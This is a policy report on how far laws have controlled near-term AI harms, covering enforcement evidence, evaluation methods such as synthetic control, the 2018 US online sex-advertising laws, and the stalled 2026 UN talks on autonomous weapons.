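# Which AI harms laws have controlled so far: the evidence from enforcement and outcomes

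## The claim under test and the laws that bear on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that carries out tasks such as recognising faces, scoring job applicants, steering drones and producing text or images. Governments regulate it through both new laws specific to AI and older laws on discrimination, privacy, fraud and consumer protection, which apply whatever tools people use. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The European Union adopted a general AI Act in 2024 and has since delayed parts of it. The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on its existing regulators.

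Much of this activity rests on the claim that legislation can handle the near-term harms of AI, meaning those that already happen or soon will. These include unfair automated decisions, misuse of facial recognition, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and job losses. The claim does not extend to the risks of the most advanced future systems, where even governments that favour regulation are less confident. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) reported that the UK's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned in December 2026 that addressing the risks of the most advanced AI was "not as easy" as passing a law.

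### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the optimistic case in a July 2023 blog post, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. The post covered risks that "are already present, or soon will be", including deepfakes, job losses and bias (WRAL TechWire, 2023). Gates compared AI with cars, recalling that society did not ban them but adopted speed limits, safety standards, licensing and drunk-driving laws (Fortune, 2023). For AI, he wrote, "We'll need to adapt old laws and adopt new ones".

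The effects of AI laws are harder to test than the comparison with cars suggests. Authorities count road deaths, so researchers can check whether fewer people die after a speed limit changes, but nobody keeps an equivalent count for most harms from AI. Gates has also grown more worried. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) describes an August 2026 essay in which he wrote that "There is no plan" for the transition, that many jobs will disappear for good, and that AI will let criminals with little skill use fraud and deepfakes against victims of every size. He still wants governments to build new institutions but doubts that they are doing so.

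Gates's phrase about old laws and new ones combines two claims that need different evidence. Many people who oppose AI-specific statutes hold that existing law already handles AI's harms. Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued this at length in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He reasoned that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for making hammers. Fraud, civil rights violations and unfair trade practices are illegal with or without AI. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar argument in *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, an interview the same firm published in July 2026. Chisholm did too in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written in October for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group.

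The hammer analogy fits cases where the victim can see the injury and find the culprit, but a job applicant rejected by a scoring program may never learn that a program was involved. Perault also concedes that prosecutors may need money and technical training before existing law has much effect on AI. Without them, a harm can continue even if the law fully prohibits it.

Officials have relied on existing law too. In April 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, joined the Justice Department and the federal agencies for consumer finance and equal employment in pledging to enforce their laws against automated systems. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," said Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair. By July 2026 the agency's attention had shifted to state laws that require changes to what AI systems produce, and it had published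 a proposed policy statement about them under an executive order. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) criticises that proposal. A general law gives an agency the power to act against a harm, but each new leadership decides whether to use that power.

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while letting states enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. It praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. For jobs, it recommended training through "non-regulatory methods" and more study of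 how AI changes work. The administration thus supports a new law against sexual deepfakes, relies mostly on existing law against fraud, and proposes no binding rule against job losses.

In Britain, by contrast, the government relies on existing regulators while a parliamentary committee wants a new statute. Computer Weekly reported from a hearing in February 2026 that at least 13 UK regulators have duties that touch AI and none works solely on it. Holmes (2026), a member of the House of Lords, argued that these bodies lack the capacity, expertise and perhaps the incentives to regulate AI meaningfully. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and a single regulator with power to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says the present system's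 faults include a lack of transparency, difficulty tracing what caused a harm, and the lack of an effective remedy. Ministers have not adopted the proposal, though a government spokesperson conceded that the existing framework may not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, added that no country has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose". If Sobel is right, supporters of a new statute can argue from the failures of existing law, but they cannot yet point to a new AI law that works.

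### The five harms

**Unfair automated decisions.** An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely makes, about something that matters to a person, such as a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Laws differ on how much human involvement stops a decision from counting as automated. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, which makes it harder for organisations to avoid the rule by having an employee approve the software's output. New York City's law on hiring software also covers tools that "substantially assist" a human decision.

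COMPAS is a much-discussed program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Curl and Rozenshtein recount that US judges have used its risk scores in sentencing for years, amid concern about racial and gender bias. They add that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. A made-up example shows why. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in A as high-risk, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the high-risk labels are correct, and the program identifies 80% of those who will reoffend. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in A who won't reoffend, or 20%, against 4 of the 80 in B, or 5%. Whether this program is fair depends on which figure the law requires a court to use. It also matters what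 would replace the program, since human decision-makers have biases too.

**Misuse of facial recognition.** Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a faceprint, a numerical template that it can compare with others. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored template, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate checks a traveller. One-to-many matching compares a face with every template in a database and returns the closest candidates. Police use it to look for unknown suspects. The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search through 10 million faces will produce about ten false matches, each of which could lead police to an innocent person.

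Better software reduces that danger but doesn't help people who never agreed to be in the database. Clearview AI built its search engine by copying billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook. The company says US police had run nearly a million searches on it by 2023.

**Deepfakes.** A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened. In 2024 Donald Trump's presidential campaign circulated AI-generated images of Kamala Harris at a communist rally and of the singer Taylor Swift as a Trump supporter. Criminals use cloned voices and faces to commit fraud. A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made with software without that person's consent. More than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material and nearly all have laws on sexual deepfakes,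 so more statutes cover deepfakes than any of the other four harms.

**Autonomous weapons**, once switched on, select and attack targets without a further human decision. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used such weapons against retreating fighters the year before, and named the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not report whether they had killed anyone in that mode. Outsiders can seldom tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

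**Job losses.** Job displacement is the loss of work to software or machines. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly because they feared losing their livelihoods to AI. Actual job losses are hard to attribute to AI because employers also cut staff when sales fall or interest rates rise. Few laws address job displacement. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives artists rights over AI imitations of their voices, as an early and narrow attempt, and they think broader laws are unlikely soon.

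### The kinds of legal tool

Lawmakers have fairly few tools for these harms. The tools differ in who has to act first, which often determines whether a law has any effect.

| Tool | What it does | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids a use | Minneapolis's 2021 ban on facial recognition by city agencies | The agencies, and someone who can detect a breach |
| Consent rule | Requires permission before a company collects or uses data | Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers faceprints | The company |
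| Audit or disclosure duty | Requires an organisation to test a tool or tell people about it | New York City's law on hiring software | The employer, and a regulator that checks |
| Right to an explanation or human review | Lets a person ask how a decision came about, or have a human reconsider it | The GDPR | The affected person |
| Removal duty | Requires a platform to take material down after a complaint | TAKE IT DOWN Act | The victim, then the platform |
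| Crime | Exposes the offender to prosecution | TAKE IT DOWN Act, for publishing sexual deepfakes | Police and prosecutors |
| Private right of action | Lets the harmed person sue without waiting for a regulator | Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | The harmed person and a lawyer |
| Treaty | Binds the states that ratify it | Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI | National governments |

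Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act combines a consent rule with a private right of action, so people can sue a company that scans their faces without permission. The act relies on these lawsuits because it gives no state regulator the job of enforcing it. Rights to an explanation also depend on the people affected, who must know that software was used to judge them and have the time to complain. A government that ratifies a treaty must still carry it out at home. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes national defence, so it does not cover military autonomous weapons.

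### What "controlled" means

A law has controlled a harm when the harm, or the conduct that causes it, has measurably fallen and there is good reason to think the law caused the fall. The law must also set a binding rule that people obey and that authorities or courts enforce. A fine alone is weak evidence of control, because the company may refuse to pay, pay and continue the conduct, or leave the market to a competitor that does the same thing from another country.

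The definition includes conduct because some harms are hard to count. Nobody can list the applicants a fairer hiring program would have selected, but an auditor can compare how often a program selects men and women. Loss of privacy has no unit of measurement, but a court can order a company to disclose how many faceprints it holds. Researchers can study sexual deepfakes by surveying victims or tracking traffic to nudify tools, which are apps, websites and chatbot features that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a sexual one. Harms from autonomous weapons are the hardest to measure because armies rarely publish how their weapons select targets.

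A "fall" also has to be measured against the harm that would have occurred without the law. When a technology is spreading quickly, a harm can grow after a law passes and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. It can also shrink for unrelated reasons, such as a company dropping a product that was losing money.

The main trackers of AI policy record little of this. The figure of 1,200 state bills comes from a service that follows legislation only as far as enactment. Stanford University's AI Index follows AI legislation in 75 countries, and Georgetown University's AGORA database holds more than 950 laws and other governance documents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, combines 28 indicators of how far governments have put its AI principles into practice. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, scores 195 governments on their readiness for AI. None of these trackers measures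 whether a harm has decreased. Public databases of AI incidents come closer, but they draw heavily on press reports, so their totals rise with journalists' interest as well as with the harm. Evidence about results therefore has to come from court files, auditors' reports, police records, surveys of victims and a small number of academic studies.

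## Five checks for judging whether a law reduced a harm

Judging whether a law has controlled a harm requires answering five questions. Is there a binding rule, meaning a legal duty or ban that is in force and covers the conduct? Do the people it covers comply? Do authorities or courts enforce it? Has the harm fallen? Did the law cause the fall? The later questions are generally harder to answer. Anyone can look up when a law took effect, but working out what would have happened without it may take a research team years.

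A law that passes one check may fail the next. Companies may obey a rule that does not reduce the harm, or the harm may decrease even though everyone ignores the law.

| Check | Evidence that answers it | Who holds the evidence | How a law can seem to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | The statute, its start dates and exemptions, court orders | Legislatures and courts | The legislature has passed the law, but it is not yet in force or exempts the people who cause the harm |
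| Compliance | Random inspections, audits, surveys of workers or users | Regulators, researchers and the companies themselves | Only the organisations that obey send in reports |
| Enforcement | Investigations, charges, judgments, payments | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | An agency announces a large fine and never collects it |
| Outcome | Victim surveys, repeated tests, incident counts | Statistical agencies, platforms, charities and researchers | Reports fall because victims stop reporting |
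| Attribution | The same measure over time, with and without the law | Researchers, who depend on data from all the others | The harm fell everywhere, or moved somewhere else |

### Binding rules and compliance

The first check is whether the law applies in practice to the conduct that worried people. The text that the legislature passed is only a starting point, because a court may have blocked the law or an exemption may cover most of that conduct. A national ban is also hard to enforce against someone who runs a website from another country.

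To measure a law's compliance rate, regulators need to know how many people or organisations the law covers. They often know how many organisations filed a report but not how many should have. New York City's law on hiring software has this difficulty, because an employer that publishes no audit may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it.

Minimum wage laws are much older than AI laws, and researchers have better ways to measure compliance with them. *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK* (2024), by Anna Stansbury of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brings together the evidence. Random inspections in the United States found violations of federal wage law at 40% of fast food workplaces and 85% of garment workplaces. Inspections prompted only by complaints would give a different picture, because they cover only workplaces where somebody dared to complain.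 In Britain, the government's Low Pay Commission estimated that employers underpaid more than 22% of workers on or near the minimum wage in 2019.

### Enforcement and the expected penalty

A count of cases shows that authorities are enforcing a law, but not whether breaking it is still worthwhile. Economists judge this by comparing the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty if caught.

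In a hypothetical case, a company saves $50,000 by skipping a test that the law requires, and the fine is $200,000. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the expected penalty is 0.10 × $200,000, or $20,000, so a company that cares only about money will skip the test. For that company to run the test, the regulator would have to catch more than one offender in four, or the fine would have to exceed $500,000. Uncollected fines lower the expected penalty because offenders don't pay them.

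Stansbury applied the same reasoning to wages. If an employer who is caught must pay *k* times the wages it withheld, complying is cheaper only when the chance of detection exceeds 1/*k*. Stansbury's data cover 160,992 federal investigations since 2005 that found employers owed wages. Officials imposed a civil penalty in only 6.5% of them, and many employers paid little more than they had saved. A typical US firm would therefore have to expect a 47% to 83% chance of detection by the Labor Department for complying to be cheaper, and for many firms the real chance is far lower.

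The statute allows up to six months in prison for wilful violations, but between 1994 and 2020 there were 38 criminal convictions and nobody went to prison. Stansbury's calculation leaves out damage to a firm's reputation, which matters to some employers, and assumes that firms are indifferent to risk.

### Outcomes and reporting bias

Reported incidents are usually the easiest outcome data to get, but they are easy to misread because a new law can change the share of victims who report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that police receive 200 reports in the year before a law and that 20% of victims report. That means there were 200 ÷ 0.20, or 1,000, incidents. If police receive 300 reports the next year and 40% of victims report, incidents have fallen to 300 ÷ 0.40, or 750, even though reports have risen by half.

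That conclusion depends heavily on the reporting rate, which researchers have to estimate, usually by asking a sample of victims whether they told anyone. If the true rate in the second year was 30%, there were still 1,000 incidents.

Police activity also distorts counts. In October 2017 the FBI led a national operation against sex trafficking, and the number of cases recorded in a dataset drawn from charities, police and news reports jumped more than six standard deviations above its monthly average. (A standard deviation measures how far a figure normally strays from its average.) *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) left that month out of its analysis because the jump did not reflect a change in trafficking. Anyone who used October as a baseline would have seen a sharp fall afterwards and might have credited it to the next law.

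Outcome data often do not exist. According to *Regulating for effectiveness*, an OECD report, fewer than half of OECD member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when designing them. If nobody measured a harm before a law took effect, researchers may be unable to reconstruct the starting point.

### Attribution: comparing places with and without the law

The simplest way to estimate a law's effect is to compare a place that adopted it with one that did not. In an invented example, monthly incidents fall from 100 to 80 in a state with a new law and from 100 to 90 in a similar state without one. The difference-in-differences is (80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10. Half of the first state's fall would probably have happened without the law, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of ten incidents a month.

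The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law the harm would have changed by the same amount in both states. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the harm changed by similar amounts in both states in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

Shifting, the movement of a harm to another place, platform or actor, can make a law look more effective than it is. In the same example, if both states would have ended at 85 without the law, and the law pushed five incidents across the border, the states would still end at 80 and 90 and the formula would still give minus 10. But the two states together would have 170 incidents, the same total as without the law.

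#### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single place makes a good comparison. The synthetic control method instead uses a weighted average of several unaffected places. Researchers choose the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to one, so that the average resembles the affected place as closely as possible before the law. They then use the same weighted average after the law's start date as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

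*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates this with the effect of German reunification in 1990 on incomes in West Germany. Before 1990, West Germany's path did not match the simple average of 16 other rich countries, but it closely matched a weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). In the decade before reunification, average output per person was $15,809 in West Germany and $15,802 in the weighted average. Afterwards West Germany fell behind the weighted average, and the result held when researchers removed any one of the five countries and recalculated.

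Readers can also use the published weights to check whether the event affected the comparison countries. If reunification slowed growth in neighbouring Austria too, the mixture grew less than it would have without reunification, and the estimate understates West Germany's loss. Abadie warns against using the method when the mixture fits poorly before the event, and notes that it cannot separate a small effect from the normal fluctuations of a volatile measure.

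A gap after the law might be chance, so researchers run a placebo test. It works as follows:

1. Measure the typical gap between the real place and its synthetic version before the law, and again afterwards.
2. Divide the later gap by the earlier one. A high ratio means that the two matched well and then parted.
3. Pretend that each comparison place adopted the law on the same date, build a synthetic version of it from the other places, and calculate its ratio.
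4. Count how many places have a ratio at least as high as that of the place with the real law, including that place itself. Divide by the total number of places, *N*.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a ratio at least this extreme if the law had no effect and every place was equally likely to be the one that adopted it. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The count includes the place with the real law, so it is at least one and the p-value is at least 1/*N*.

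*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) shows how a small number of comparison units limits the p-value. A well-known study of a 1988 California tobacco law compared 39 states, and California had the highest ratio, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. A study of Spain's 17 regions could not get below 1/17, or 0.059, however large the effect. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), one comparison of ten forum sections had a minimum p-value of 0.10. Comparisons this small cannot reach the 0.05 threshold, so missing it is not evidence that a law failed.

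Lei and Sudijono propose a refinement that leaves out two places at a time, which produces many more reference values. For California it gives a p-value of 0.024. They also tested the assumption that every state was equally likely to pass the law, which is doubtful because states choose their own laws. The California p-value stays below 0.05 under moderate departures from this assumption, up to the point where the states' chances differ from an equal chance by a factor of about 1.4.

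### The 2018 US laws on online sex advertising

The clearest example of shifting comes from outside AI. On March 21, 2018, the US Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a package of bills against online sex trafficking. It removed websites' legal immunity for knowingly assisting sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. Two days later, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its US personals section. The Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, on April 6, and the law took effect on April 11.

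The law created a binding rule, but prosecutors rarely used it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new criminal provision by March 2021. No court had ordered compensation under it, and a judge had dismissed the only civil claim the auditors found. Justice Department officials explained that the law was new and that older statutes worked well. Prosecutors had charged Backpage's founders with money laundering, for example, which was an offence long before 2018.

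The two sites closed across the whole country at once and left no unaffected city for comparison, so Zeng and colleagues had to adapt the difference-in-differences method to measure outcomes. They ranked 153 cities by the number of sex advertisements per resident on Craigslist and Backpage before the closures. If the closures had an effect, it should have been larger in the cities that used the sites most. Heavy-use and light-use cities had followed similar trends before the closures.

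Advertisers quickly moved to other sites. By the seventh month, every 100 advertisements lost from the two sites had led to 73 new ones elsewhere, and more than three quarters of the increase was on sites based abroad. At least two of the remaining sites moved their registration out of the United States that year, one to Paris and one to Britain. The researchers found no statistically significant change in reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, killings of women or rapes.

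The evidence for shifting is stronger than the evidence that trafficking stayed the same. Zeng and colleagues describe their null results as precise, but the standard error of the trafficking estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is about six times the estimate itself, so the data are compatible with a fall or a rise of roughly a quarter. The trafficking figures also come from reports, which the researchers acknowledge are subject to bias.

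GAO used different evidence (interviews, court records and visits to the sites) and found the same movement overseas. It also reported that investigators now had more difficulty gathering evidence, partly because so many operators were abroad. But it concluded that nobody could attribute the changes to the law rather than to the Backpage seizure, because the two came five days apart. The market had moved once before without a new law. In 2010, Craigslist removed its adult section under pressure from state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers went to Backpage.

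Harms do not always shift elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues point to research on online piracy, which found that closing or blocking a few large sites mostly sent users to other sites, while disrupting many at once moved some people to legal services. How far a harm shifts seems to depend on how many alternatives remain and how easily people can find them. After the 2018 closures, a search for "escort sites" returned nearly all of the surviving sites in the top twenty results.

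### Three objections to a negative verdict

Defenders of a law that appears to have failed often reply that **it is too early to tell**. They are sometimes right, because courts take years to decide cases and some harms respond slowly. Abadie suggests using leading indicators, which are measures that should change before the final outcome does. In the sex advertising case, the number of advertisements was such an indicator. The study covered only nine months after the closures, but use of the alternative sites was still growing at the end, so a delayed benefit looked unlikely. When leading indicators are flat or missing, it is fair to conclude that nobody has yet shown an effect.

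**Deterrence** can also explain a lack of prosecutions. If a law frightens everyone into obeying, there will be few cases, and a critic may mistake success for neglect. But measurements of the harm should then show a fall. Stansbury cites two studies of US states which found that higher penalties reduced wage violations, so researchers can detect deterrence when they have outcome data and places to compare. Fear of the fine is a poor explanation for a lack of cases if the offence remains profitable after allowing for the chance of being caught. Where nobody can measure the harm, deterrence is harder to rule out, but there is no evidence that the law succeeded either.

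A finding that a law did not reduce a harm can be wrong if **firms changed before the law took effect**. Craigslist acted 19 days before the 2018 law took effect on April 11, so a study comparing the months before and after that date would have counted some of the law's possible effect in the baseline, making the effect look smaller. Abadie recommends backdating, which means measuring the law's effect from a date before anyone could have reacted to it. With synthetic control, this does not create a false effect, because the method estimates each period separately and can show no change in the early ones. But backdating makes it harder to attribute a change to the law, because a longer window can include more events that could also explain the change.

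## Autonomous weapons: talks without a binding rule

No treaty in force sets limits specific to autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them as it does to other weapons, and some armies have written their own policies, but attempts to control this harm have not passed the first check, whether a binding rule covers the conduct. Governments had a chance to start negotiating such a rule when they met in Geneva in November 2026, but they put the decision off until 2028.

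### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law governs how armies may fight. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to check a target, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules and requires states to review whether using each new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the three rules as binding custom and reviews weapons under its own policy. States carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

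Governments at the Geneva talks agree that these rules cover autonomous weapons but disagree about whether the rules are specific enough. An officer who orders an artillery strike on a bridge can estimate how many civilians are near it, but one who sends a drone to search 20 square kilometres for tanks for an hour doesn't know where it will find one or who will be nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), argues that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. Existing law sets no numerical limit on the search's area or duration, or on how often the software may mistake a bus for a tank.

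Opponents of a treaty reply that general rules are enough because they already forbid attacks that a commander cannot direct at a military target. Russia's delegate made this argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have caused widespread devastation for civilians. Neither side can cite a comparison of similar attacks with and without autonomy.

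Responsibility is also in dispute. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If software picks the wrong target and nobody foresaw the mistake, a court may have no one to convict, although the state may still owe compensation.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use.

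### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national policy is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding where and when to release the weapon, without approving each strike. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and stop or get further instructions if it can't.

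A panel of senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some types are exempt, including human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the panel's review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

The directive binds only the Pentagon's own staff. It places no duty on Russia or China, it gives an injured civilian no right to sue, and the secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 statute requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, but does not require it to keep the directive. The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons that have passed or skipped the review, so outsiders cannot measure compliance. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc,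 2026) notes that the Pentagon, whose interest in these weapons is growing, set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

### Twelve years of talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up an expert group in 2016. The group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

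In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked world leaders to finish negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair revised during the talks. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

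The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat thought that the US position had hardened over six months and that Washington now preferred something closer to guidelines (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The United States had formally approached at least six countries for support.

The group adopted a shortened report by consensus on September 4. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that using one lawfully requires human judgment and control. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute. Panama said the lost material included ethical considerations and practical guidance on exercising human control. The US delegate praised the report as a major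 advance and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened on November 16. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

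Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, including the European Union (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates got around this by meeting informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, as Stanciuc recounted. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

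*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) records how the central sentence changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
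| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the last change, telling AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The expert group will work on the text through 2027 and 2028 before states decide whether it should be binding.

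Consensus gave every state a veto, which most helped governments that were content with existing law. If the conference had ended with nothing, Russia and the United States could have kept developing weapons as before. The treaty's supporters needed an agreed text, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving without one. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how broad support can be there, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

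Thöni called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Some observers and former military officials now want a separate process that no single state can block, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In September, South Africa, which supports binding negotiations, had warned against this, fearing that rival forums would deepen divisions. It valued the CCW for including states with very different security interests. A treaty without the main military powers would be easier to write, but it would not bind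 the armies building most of these weapons.

### What armies are using

In many systems called AI weapons, a person still chooses or approves the target. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation in the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about software that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check each target. A treaty on weapons that attack without a human decision would probably not cover such software, even if the human check is very brief.

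In Ukraine, both armies have responded to radio jamming by automating the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If that is roughly right, armies have a strong reason to use autonomous navigation whatever diplomats decide. A human still selects the target, so these drones don't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

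Some weapons can select and strike targets by themselves. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to search for enemy radars and dive into them since the 1990s, and some warships carry guns that can shoot down missiles automatically. The evidence is much thinner for weapons that hunt vehicles or people. *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight* (Hambling 2023, New Scientist) reports that the maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone said it had carried out autonomous strikes on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could find and choose targets by itself. Both sources may be biased, since the company sells the drone it described and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

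In November 2026 Stop Killer Robots said that autonomous technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already on the battlefield, a description that also covers software like Lavender. ABC News reported a narrower claim from activists, that armies had in select instances, but not widely, used drones capable of striking independently. Nobody publishes a count of such attacks or their victims, so researchers would have no baseline for judging whether a treaty worked.

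### Two earlier bans

The ICRC points to the CCW's own Protocol IV as proof that early action works. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it in October 1995, under the same consensus rule, and it took effect in 1998. No army is confirmed to have used such a weapon to blind enemy troops in battle since then. States also had few of these weapons to destroy. China reportedly made only about 22 ZM-87s, the best-known example, before production stopped in 2000.

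It is hard to tell how much of this the protocol caused. Blinding lasers might have stayed rare without it, since the Pentagon renounced them in September 1995, weeks before the protocol's adoption, and armies had other ways to disable an enemy. But the campaign for a ban may have prompted the Pentagon's decision, in which case the prospect of a law was already having an effect. Either way, no major power was determined to keep blinding lasers, whereas several are now investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

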